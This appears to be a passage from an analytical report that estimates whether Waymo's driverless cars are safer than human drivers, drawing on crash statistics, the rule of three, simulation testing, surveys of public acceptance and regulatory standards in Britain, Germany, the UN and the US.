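Five of the remaining six look like one-offs. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a Waymo that was moving at 35 miles an hour, and the car braked but ran over his foot. In the other four crashes, one Waymo stopped on a freeway, another blocked a cyclist's way in a crosswalk, another braked for a dog, and another hit a child near a school. Five out of 78 gives a 6 percent chance that the next serious crash will be of a new kind. The fleet probably drove at least 100 million miles in those months, so new kinds appeared about once per 20 million miles.

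This estimate is rough because it depends on how finely we divide the crashes. One of the 12 drivers who hit a stopped Waymo seems to have backed into it twice on purpose, and we could easily count that crash as a separate kind. If we counted 15 one-offs instead of five, the chance would be 19 percent. The method also estimates the chance of a new kind of crash, which can happen in a routine situation, and it doesn't estimate how severe that crash will be.

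### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Statisticians often use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the rate of an event that has not yet happened. If fatal crashes happen at random at a steady rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn), which drops to 5 percent when rn is about 3. After n miles without a fatal crash, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

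Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as people. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove a car safe before the public used it.

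Koopman's similar rule of thumb is to test for three to ten times the expected distance between critical mishaps. At one expected mishap per 100 million miles, the upper end is a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

Waymo's fleet now drives more than four million miles a week, so it can meet the smaller of RAND's two requirements, 275 million miles, in about 16 months. The larger requirement, 8.8 billion miles, would still take about 42 years at that pace. Either way, a company can only drive that far by carrying the public, so the evidence comes too late to inform the decision to carry passengers.

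The rule of three also assumes that the car stays the same. If a developer replaced its software every six weeks, each version would drive about 24 million miles. Even if a version had no fatal crashes, the upper limit on its rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, several times the human rate. Combining miles from different versions is reasonable only if most updates change little.

### Fatal crashes so far

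The best human benchmark for Waymo's fatal crashes comes from Teoh and colleagues. In the areas and years they studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, counting each vehicle separately, over about 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six over 271.3 million miles.

Waymo's cars appear to have been in two fatal crashes, regardless of fault. In one, on January 19, 2025, a Tesla traveling at a reported 98 miles an hour hit several vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, according to the law firm Hastings and Hastings. A 27-year-old man and his dog died.

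The other fatal crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's account that its car was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The rider fell into the next lane, where another car hit him. Understanding AI reports that he died at the hospital.

Waymo's own table can be used to check the count of two fatal crashes. Waymo reports three crashes with a serious injury or a death through June 2026, and its city figures imply two in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area. One of the fatal crashes happened in each place. The other San Francisco crash may be one from October 2024. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes that crash, in which a car crossed the center line and pushed an SUV into a stopped Waymo,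 seriously injuring someone. If so, the count is complete for these cities unless someone died in a crash that the table leaves out. The table omits crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo and those for which Waymo has no police report yet. The Dallas death in August that CBS News reported is outside both the period and the five areas.

Two fatal crashes, against the six expected of human drivers over the same distance, are too few to show that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes. With two events, the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number runs from 0.2 to 7.2, which includes six. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes over this distance about 6 percent of the time.

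The benchmark of six is uncertain too. It includes trucks and motorcycles, and fast suburban roads where people have many severe crashes and Waymo's cars have driven little. If the right number were four, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 24 percent chance of doing this well. But Waymo's taxis may do more of their driving at night, which would make six too low.

The evidence is somewhat clearer if we count only the fatal crashes each driver started. By these accounts, a Waymo has not yet made the first mistake in a fatal crash, so by the rule of three, the rate of such crashes is probably below 1.1 per 100 million miles. In the Arizona crashes that Scanlon and colleagues replayed, 57 percent of the drivers they simulated had made the initial mistake. If that share held for the benchmark, human drivers would have started 3.4 fatal crashes over the same distance, and the chance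 of seeing none would be only about 3 percent. This points in Waymo's favor, but the 57 percent comes from one suburb, and Waymo wrote the account of the Tempe crash.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) is still fair about deaths, but too skeptical about injuries in the cities where Waymo operates. The question about deaths may be answered soon. If Waymo doubled its mileage and had four fatal crashes where human drivers would be expected to have 12, the probability of so few by chance would be below 1 percent.

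### New cities, freeways and weather

All these estimates assume that future driving will resemble past driving, but Waymo plans to expand into new conditions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company had opened to the public in ten American cities by early 2026 and planned to add London, where cars drive on the left. Waymo's published crash comparison covers only five areas. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also consider the data limited because the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads.

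Each expansion to a new city brings events that were too rare to matter in the earlier cities or could not happen there. Suppose ice on a bridge deck causes a dangerous situation once per five million miles in a northern city. Waymo's record in Phoenix and Los Angeles, however long, provides no data on this hazard. The fleet also has an 82 percent chance of driving its first million miles in the new city without encountering it.

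Freeways can make failures more harmful as well as more frequent. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane a short distance past the ramp, where there was no shoulder. According to Understanding AI, four vehicles got around it safely over the next two minutes. Then an SUV tried to pass and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain. Stopping when unsure is usually safe on a city street but can be one of the most dangerous choices on a freeway.

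Expanding the conditions in which a car can operate can also remove novel events. The car on US 101 stopped because it had reached the edge of its operating conditions. A Waymo in Miami stopped for the same reason in March 2026. A rider said it blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes after roadworks led it to the boundary of its operating area. A car that could drive on the freeway would not have needed to stop in either place.

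Waymo's move to Atlanta is the best evidence so far that its cars adapt to a new city. Waymo (2026) reports 86 percent fewer injury crashes there than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles, and says that safety also held up when it added airports and joined its Bay Area service into one region. This is good evidence about ordinary injuries in another warm city, but weak evidence about severe crashes. Through June, the cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and a fleet no safer than them would have a 15 percent chance of having none.

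### Many cars failing at once

Human drivers make most of their mistakes separately. But driverless cars from one company share software, maps, data connections and support staff, so a single fault can affect all of them at once, as the San Francisco power cut showed. In early April 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, part of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan at about the same time, some of them on freeways. Understanding AI says several crashes seem to have resulted.

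Failures that affect many cars at once are hard to predict from past driving records. Suppose a fleet of 4,000 cars averages one stalled car a day. If the cars stall independently, three years of driving will include about 1,100 stalls, enough to estimate the rate very well. If all 4,000 cars instead stall together once every 11 years, the average is the same, but a three-year record has a 76 percent chance of including no stalls.

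For events that affect a whole city, years of service in each city are a better measure of experience than miles driven. Teoh and colleagues date Waymo's public service to 2020 in Phoenix, 2022 in San Francisco and 2023 in Los Angeles. With the newer service in Austin and Atlanta, the total by June 2026 was roughly 15 city-years. If an event such as a major earthquake has not happened in that time, then by the rule of three its rate could still be as high as one every five years in each city. Geologists can estimate the earthquake rate much better than that, but nobody has a comparable forecast of how the fleet would behave in an earthquake.

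Simultaneous failures can also do more harm than the same number of separate ones. Traffic can drive around one stalled car, but a thousand cars stalled at once can close the routes that ambulances and tow trucks need. N therefore rises with the number of cars that fail, which an average based on single stalls would not reflect.

A bad software update is the most preventable of these failures, because the developer can release it gradually. Suppose a new version causes one extra injury crash per million miles, and engineers need a week after the first such crash to find the fault and undo the update. A fleet driving four million miles a week would have about four extra crashes in that week. If only 5 percent of the cars had the update, the fleet would have about 0.2 extra crashes. However, detection would be slower, because the smaller group would take about five weeks on average to have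 its first such crash.

### One fix for the whole fleet

Shared software also lets every car benefit from one car's mistake. After a single Waymo drove into floodwater in April 2026, the company restricted its whole fleet the same day. Human drivers learn from their own close calls, but seldom from those of other drivers.

Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so an event that happens once per ten million miles happens to them about 330,000 times a year, almost always to someone who has never encountered it before. A fleet of Waymo's size would encounter it about 20 times a year. If the developer found a complete fix after the first few, the cars would handle all the later ones.

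Fixing a problem after it first appears prevents much less harm when the problem is very rare. A fleet driving 200 million miles a year would meet any given kind of Koopman's 100-billion-mile surprises about once in 500 years, so fixing that kind would prevent almost nothing. Fixes would prevent more harm in larger fleets. If driverless cars did all American driving, each of the 100,000 kinds would appear about 33 times a year, making 3.3 million unsafe surprises annually if none were fixed. If developers fixed each kind immediately after its first appearance, there would be 100,000 in all. Fixing every kind within a year would take about 270 successful fixes a day, and competing companies would have to share what they learned, as Koopman recommends.

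A sensible response to one rare event can also make another worse. The Waymo that ran over the teenager's foot in Scottsdale stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a collision because of the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian.

The ability to fix a whole fleet is an advantage over human drivers, and probably a large one for events that recur every few million miles. But it can't be assumed in advance to reduce harm from events that would be catastrophic the first time they happened.

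### Simulating rare events

Simulating realistic traffic has the same problem as road testing, because nearly all the miles are uneventful. Liu and colleagues propose a Driving Intelligence Test that makes dangerous events more common and then corrects the result for their increased frequency.

One method starts with simulated traffic based on recordings of human driving. To produce crashes, it makes each simulated driver occasionally fail to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a short time. It then adjusts how often each kind of error happens until the mix of crashes resembles the mix on real roads. At each moment, the simulator finds the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the car under test by multiplying the chance of each maneuver by the chance that it would lead to a collision. It makes that vehicle's dangerous maneuvers much more likely and doesn't change how the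 other vehicles behave.

The correction, called importance sampling, gives a crash less weight the more the simulator raised the probability of the events that led to it. Suppose drivers dangerously cut in front of the car once in 100,000 encounters, and the simulator raises this to one in ten. Cut-ins are then 10,000 times too common, so each resulting crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. If 10,000 simulated encounters produce 1,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes, the weighted total is 0.005 crashes, or one per two million encounters. At the real cut-in rate, the simulator would have to run an average of two million encounters to produce one crash.

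The method is mathematically sound, but its estimate is accurate only if the natural frequencies it starts from are accurate. If it assumes that dangerous cut-ins happen once in 100,000 encounters and they really happen once in 10,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. The human error rates are a particular concern because they follow the categories and shares in NHTSA's survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007. The adjustment also assumes that doubling the rate of an error doubles the crashes it causes, which Liu and colleagues say holds only for small changes.

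The simulator uses a model of human driving, in place of the car under test, to identify dangerous maneuvers and make them more frequent. This speeds up testing when the car has trouble in the same situations as people. Situations that are hard only for the car stay as rare as they were, so the test is slowest at finding the failures that matter most in this comparison.

The test also assumes that the car's sensors and perception work, and examines how the car behaves in traffic. It could show that a car brakes too hard when two drivers cut in at once, but not that it misjudges a pickup towed backwards, unless someone added one to the simulation. Koopman objects that simulation "only tests things you have thought of", while Liu and colleagues say their method can reveal unknown failures. Both can be right, because a simulator can combine familiar vehicles in ways that nobody planned but can't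 produce an object that nobody added to it.

Liu and colleagues pair this with a Behavioral Competency Test, a set of tasks like those in a driving exam, such as responding to a pedestrian crossing. They assume that a car that passes one version of a task will probably pass similar versions. They expect this to hold over a narrower range for harder versions, so they test those more densely. They justify the exam with a study that found no unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior before more than 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes. That is a good reason to keep testing ordinary driving, but a count of past crashes can't show how much harm unseen events will do.

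### Break-even with a range of frequencies

We can apply the break-even formula to Waymo's record without knowing f exactly. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77, but nobody has published what share of Waymo's injury crashes happened in novel situations. The table uses three assumed shares. It keeps the worked example's invented crash chances of 10 percent per novel event for the machine and 1 percent for people.

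| Share of Waymo's injury crashes in novel situations | Novel events per million miles now | Break-even frequency | Increase needed to reach break-even | Increase needed if the machine's novel crashes are five times as severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.7 | 35 | 52 times | 9.6 times |
| 50 percent | 3.4 | 38 | 11 times | 2.1 times |
| 100 percent | 6.7 | 41 | 6 times | 1.1 times |

If the machine's novel crashes are about as severe as other injury crashes, novel events would have to become at least six times as common before human drivers did less damage than the machine. In a new city with twice as many novel events, the machine would still do less damage. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, shown in the bottom right cell, an increase of about 10 percent would be enough to reverse the comparison.

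That cell is hard to reconcile with Waymo's crashes so far, which have been milder than human drivers'. About 1.7 percent of Waymo's injury crashes involved a serious injury or death, compared with about 5.7 percent in the human benchmark. The severe column is more useful as a warning about freeways, where a similar mistake could do much more harm.

Catastrophic events that have not happened yet need a separate allowance. By the rule of three, fatal crashes that the machine starts could be as frequent as 0.011 per million miles. At USDOT's values, one fatal crash counts as much as 45 injury crashes, so this would add the equivalent of at most 0.5 injury crashes per million miles to the machine's total. Waymo's lead would shrink from 3.1 to 2.6 injury crashes per million miles. At that frequency, the lead would disappear only if each of these crashes did as much harm as about six ordinary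 fatal crashes. The limit of 0.011 holds however many kinds of rare event there are, but only for the places, roads and software that produced the record.

For a new city, the frequency of novel events is much easier to measure than the death rate. A developer could send out cars with trained operators and have reviewers count the novel situations the cars meet, using a list fixed in advance. If the true frequency were the middle break-even figure of 38 per million miles, the cars would meet about 19 in half a million miles, and the chance of counting ten or fewer would be only 2 percent. Waymo's fleet drives half a million miles in less than a day, so even a small test fleet could finish the count within months.

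## Whether lower total harm settles the judgement

Even if a developer makes all these measurements and finds that its cars do less total harm than human drivers, a regulator still has to decide whether that is enough. Some argue that it is, because a death is equally bad whether a drunk driver or a software fault caused it, and more people die every month that the safer driver is not on the road. Critics reply that it also matters who gets hurt and how.

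### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated the harm from delaying automated cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures they modeled.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
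|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020, when 10 percent safer than people | 2040, when nearly perfect |
| Time until they do 80 percent of American driving | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-introduction case, the cars become about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035. Kalra and Groves ran 500 futures with different assumptions. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500, and in the near term in most.

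Very little of this gain comes from the first cars. If cars that are 10 percent safer do 10 percent of the driving, they prevent 1 percent of road deaths, or about 370 a year at the 2016 toll. If cars that are 90 percent safer do 80 percent of the driving, they prevent about 27,000. The result therefore depends on the assumption that cars improve faster when the public uses them in large numbers. If simulation and small test fleets could improve them just as fast, they would be nearly perfect by 2035, and waiting would lead to far fewer extra deaths.

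The model also leaves out hacking, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*. Kalra's spouse was president of a driverless-vehicle company at the time, though RAND says this did not influence the work.

Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash by even a fairly safe car "could grind the industry to a halt", and thought the right safety threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Suppose a backlash would cut the lives saved by early introduction from 1.1 million to an invented figure of 300,000. Early introduction would still save more lives on average than later introduction unless the chance of a backlash was above 65 percent.

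Neither scenario has happened. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, and the ones that did arrive were taxis in a few cities. Given Waymo's low injury rate, the choice today is more about whether to accept a machine that is very good on average but has specific, known faults than about whether to accept a mediocre machine now or an excellent one later.

### Two arguments from drug trials

Jonathan Slotkin, the neurosurgeon who called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough", compares them to a drug so effective that researchers stop the trial early because continuing to give anyone a placebo would be unethical. In NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), he compares each day's road deaths to losing a plane with more than 100 people on board.

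Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* also presents the opposite argument, from *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*. One of the book's authors writes that a drug trial with as many deaths as driverless-car testing would surely have been halted, and that the drug company could not have excused the deaths by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway.

Slotkin's comparison is closer to how trials work. Monitors compare patients who get the drug with those who don't, so deaths among treated patients are not enough to stop a trial if more untreated patients are dying. But trials assign patients at random, and no study of robotaxis has used random assignment. Patients also agree to take part, whereas pedestrians haven't agreed to share crossings with driverless cars or with drunk drivers. The lack of consent therefore doesn't favor human driving, but it is a reason to care about risks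 to people outside the car.

In May 2026, Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organized an open letter asking governments to remove barriers to driverless cars. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports that 18 other clinicians signed it at first. The letter relied on a study by Waymo employees that found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. It also asked for every company to report standardized safety data. That reporting is essential to the first request, because an argument from total harm can't support a company that doesn't publish its mileage.

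Anyone who judges by totals should count harm per person as well as per mile. If driverless cars caused 20 percent fewer deaths per mile but were cheap enough to increase driving by 30 percent, deaths would rise by 4 percent. Zipper argues that robotaxis are likely to increase driving because people find them pleasant to use, and Streetsblog USA cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15 percent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars. The extra trips have some value to the people who take them, but they expose others to risk.

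### Koopman's case against a single total

In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman treats a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. He imagines that every American car becomes driverless tomorrow and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children in marked crosswalks in school zones, each hit by a car that was speeding and had just run a red light. He stresses that he does not expect this to happen, but argues that the public would not, and should not, accept the result just because 30,000 fewer people had died.

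The deaths in this example form a risk hot spot, a pattern of harm concentrated in one situation or on one group of people. Koopman's other examples include breaking traffic laws, failing to slow down near playgrounds, and protecting the car at other people's expense, such as by stopping in a lane and blocking an ambulance. He points out that companies already use the idea when they criticize human drivers for drinking and distraction.

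He also rejects the defense that a crash was someone else's fault. If another driver runs a red light and the driverless car has time to stop but doesn't, the crash is avoidable even though the other driver is to blame. By this standard, it isn't enough that Waymo's cars seem not to have made the first mistake in a fatal crash.

Koopman's alternative comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who proposed setting a threshold for each requirement and accepting any option that meets them all. Extra safety in one respect can't make up for falling short in another, just as extra air can't keep someone alive without water. The table applies Koopman's suggested constraints to what is publicly known about Waymo.

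| Constraint | Waymo's record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No more statistical harm than comparable human driving | Met for injuries on the streets it serves, uncertain for deaths |
| Avoids crashes as well as a competent commercial driver | Promising simulations, but no direct comparison |
| No substantial increase in risk to an identifiable group | Far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists |
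| No unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall | Closed-lane fault still without a full remedy in November, though freeway trips had stopped |
| Obeys road rules unless there is a good reason not to | Repeatedly passed stopped school buses |
| No behavior that could cost a person their license | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Meets industry safety standards | An outside audit approved its remote assistance, which is only part of the system |
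| Does not worsen the safety of transport as a whole | Unknown |

A regulator who applied the whole list strictly would probably not have approved Waymo's service in 2026, despite its low injury rate. Whether refusing approval would have been right depends on the alternative.

### Both positions on the same numbers

A veto can lead to more deaths if people have to drive instead. Suppose that 400 (an invented figure) of the 40,000 people human drivers kill each year are children at school crossings.

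In Koopman's example, driverless cars kill 10,000 children at school crossings and nobody anywhere else. If people did all the driving near those crossings, deaths would fall to about 400, so someone who cared only about the total would also want people to drive there. The example refutes the claim that any machine safer than people is good enough, but not the claim that fewer deaths are better.

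The two positions disagree when nobody can separate the hot spot from the rest of the driving. Suppose the machines kill 500 children a year at crossings and 9,500 people elsewhere, and the only choice is to accept or reject them everywhere. They kill a quarter more children at crossings than human drivers do, which is a substantial increase in risk to an identifiable group. But a veto is very hard to defend on these numbers, because rejecting the machines would save 100 children a year at crossings while 30,100 more people would die elsewhere, some of them also children.

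Koopman's other thought experiment, in which riders in driverless cars face no risk but the risk to pedestrians triples, is harder to judge. Human drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians in 2022, so about 22,600 would die. Total deaths would fall by more than 17,000, but about 15,000 more pedestrians would die, many of them too poor to use driverless cars.

A single total can still give pedestrian deaths more weight. If everyone else's deaths disappear, about 32,500 lives are saved but 15,000 more pedestrians die. The two sides balance when a pedestrian's death counts about 2.2 times as much as another death, so the machine is acceptable if it counts double and unacceptable if it counts triple. Koopman objects that no single set of weights can settle such a conflict, because it lets one group's safety override another's. But a threshold for "substantial" risk transfer also involves a judgement,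 though a less visible one, about how much one group's safety is worth in other people's lives.

The school bus failures are a real test case. Waymo's fleet drives about 17 million miles a month, with a reported 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, so pausing it for a month and having humans drive those miles would cause roughly 50 more injury crashes. At the earlier rough estimate of one violation per 1,200 school bus encounters, the cars would illegally pass about seven buses in that month. Even if one pass in 100 injured a child, which is an invented and probably high figure, the pause would prevent about 0.07 injuries.

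Stopping the cars only at school pick-up and drop-off times would do less harm. If those hours account for a tenth of the miles, the restriction would cause about five more injury crashes a month, which is still more than it would prevent. Total harm is therefore lower if the cars keep driving while Waymo works on a fix. The argument for a restriction has to be that the law gives children near a school bus special protection, and that a company shouldn't expose them to a known fault for the benefit of its riders. That is a serious argument, but acting on it would mean more injuries to other people.

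### How safe people want machines to be

Experiments consistently find that people want machines to be much safer than human drivers. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, surveyed 4,566 Americans in three studies. In the first, half the participants said how much safer than average a self-driving taxi would have to be for them to ride in it, and the other half answered the same question about a human taxi driver. Only 11 percent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than average. When both were 75 or 90 percent safer than average, people were less willing to ride with a machine than with a human driver.

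This is partly because people overrate their own driving, so a car slightly better than the average driver has little appeal to them. In the second study, the median participant claimed to be safer than 76 percent of American drivers.

In the third study, Shariff and colleagues told half the participants that most people overrate themselves. These participants lowered their own ranking from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st and accepted less safe human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change significantly. Overconfidence therefore can't be the whole explanation.

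In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 549 people in South Korea and 499 in China whether they would accept various frequencies of crashes, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. Half the participants considered human driving and half considered self-driving cars. The researchers compared the frequencies that equal shares of each group accepted and found that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers in terms of deaths. For injuries, the ratio was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

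Waymo's reported injury rate is 5.6 times lower than its human benchmark, so it would meet the injury standard that survey participants set in both countries. But the same survey's results are a reason not to turn such answers directly into law. The death rate that half of the Korean participants would accept from human driving was about one eighth of the country's actual rate, so a law based on their answers would also prohibit human driving at its current level of safety.

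In a separate experiment, Liu, Wang and Vincent told 292 Chinese students about a taxi driver or a self-driving car with the same average safety record. Students found the self-driving car's risk less acceptable, and lower trust explained the difference better than fear did.

The relevant question is both how risky people find automated cars and how risky they find the human drivers around them. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) notes that studies usually measure the first and seldom the second.

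### Who gets the blame

People also blame human and machine drivers differently, but they don't always blame the machine more. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) gave participants stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. A main driver controlled the car and a second driver could step in, and either could be a person or a machine.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less if its partner was a person. A machine that was the main driver received 57 out of 100 points of blame when a person failed to correct it and 68 when another machine did, although it behaved the same way in both cases. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore be too lenient with faulty software in cars that people supervise.

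Something similar could happen with remote assistance. After the January 12 school bus case, people could easily blame the agent in Michigan who answered "No" and overlook the software that needed the agent's help. The experiments didn't test remote agents, so this is only a guess.

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, studied cars with a single driver. Their second experiment separated simple, complex and novel situations. In one novel situation, the driver had to cross the center line illegally to get around a stationary vehicle. The 317 participants each read five stories in which either a person or a machine made a mistake and crashed, then rated how much the driver was to blame.

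Blame for people and machines combined averaged about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants blamed machines slightly more than people overall for the same mistakes, though the difference was inconclusive in simple situations. They did not excuse machines in novel situations, even though they rated those situations as harder for a machine than simple ones.

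How strongly people blame simple mistakes helps explain why driving past a stopped school bus causes such outrage. Henry Liu, who directs a transportation research center at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that about 95 percent of the situations in which automated cars crash or give up control are routine for people.

Mistakes that people would avoid may also reduce trust more than other mistakes. In the experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants tried to recognize an image, saw an automated aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Over 40 trials, their trust fell more after the aid failed than it rose after the aid succeeded. The drop was slightly larger when the participant had been right without help, but the difference was only marginally significant, and an image test is very different from riding in a car.

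### What these reactions can justify

These experiments show how people react to machine failures, but not how much a death caused by a machine should count. If 11 percent of people would ride in a slightly safer car, the unwillingness of the other 89 percent doesn't establish a moral reason to forbid it.

Their reaction to easy mistakes has some logic. If a person drove past a flashing school bus without noticing it, we would reasonably doubt their ability to handle anything harder. That inference is weaker for a machine, because tasks that are easy for people can be hard for it, and vice versa. It can react faster than any person to a car cutting in and still misunderstand a road crew. An easy mistake is most informative when little else is known about the machine. After 271 million miles, the injury rate already includes injuries from such mistakes, so a new one is mainly evidence of a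 risk of rarer, more severe harm.

Public attitudes also affect total harm indirectly, because a safer car saves nobody if people refuse to ride in it or a city bans it after one shocking crash. Koopman argues that no statistic will reassure people who see a picture of a child on a sled hit by a robotaxi in a crosswalk. In Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video". Koopman is probably right about how the public would react, but Adkins is probably also right that one picture would be poor evidence of how safe the cars are.

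### What regulators require

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims: approved self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads should become safer overall. The first aim is stricter than a comparison with average driving because a careful and competent driver isn't drunk or looking at a phone.

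A car that drove into a closed lane would be doing something such a driver avoids. But the Act refers to a level of safety, not to every maneuver, so regulators could still approve the car if they judged it safe enough overall. They could also suspend or change the approval if the car broke traffic law. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so it has not yet been tested on a car that is safer in some situations than in others.

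United Nations rules, which many countries apply but the United States does not, set tests for particular situations. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on highways while a person stays ready to take over. They must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. When a slower car cuts in, the regulation gives a formula for what counts as preventable. The system must avoid a crash if the time left before impact, in seconds, is more than

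v / 12 + 0.35

where v is the difference in speed in meters per second. If the other car is 10 meters per second slower (about 22 miles an hour), the limit is about 1.2 seconds, provided its sideways movement was visible for about 0.7 seconds beforehand.

A system that fails this test can't make up for it by being excellent at something else. But a system could pass every listed test and still have an odd weakness that nobody thought to test for. Broader UN rules drafted for driverless vehicles partly address this by requiring the developer to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) and to report problems that appear in use.

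Germany's ethics commission came closest to judging automated driving by total harm. In 2017 it concluded that approval is justified only if a system promises less harm than human driving, and that unavoidable remaining risks are then no reason to reject it. But it also put the protection of individuals above other utilitarian considerations, and said that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles added conditions that apply however little harm the vehicles cause on average. The car must be able to follow traffic rules by itself, and must bring itself to a safe stop if it could continue only by breaking them. Authorities must also approve the area where it drives.

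US federal law doesn't require approval of driving software before a company uses it, though states such as California issue their own permits. The company must recall a vehicle if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. A low overall crash rate doesn't remove that duty, which is why Waymo recalled cars for passing stopped school buses although it had reported no collisions in those incidents. A recall usually requires a repair but doesn't order the vehicles off the road in the meantime.

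| Standard | Does it require lower total harm? | Effect of a repeated failure at something easy for people |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's 2024 Act | Yes, as an aim for the country's roads | Counts against the car, but regulators decide how much |
| UN Regulation 157 | No | Blocks approval if a required test reveals it |
| Germany's guidelines and 2021 law | Yes, under the guidelines | Can block approval if the car can't follow traffic rules |
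| US defect recalls | No | Leads to a repair if the risk is unreasonable |

Recalls have the opposite weakness, because they depend on finding a specific fault. Koopman imagines a city where every driverless car drives like an average 18-year-old. The cars miss subtle warnings and rely too much on quick reactions, but no single defect explains their crashes. If they replaced older and safer drivers, the roads would become more dangerous, and regulators might find nothing to recall. A regulator who also required a positive risk balance would catch this if companies had to publish their mileage.

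A state can use permits to restrict a machine that is safer overall but fails at something easy, without banning it entirely. When California banned Waymo's cars from freeways, for example, they could continue driving on city streets.
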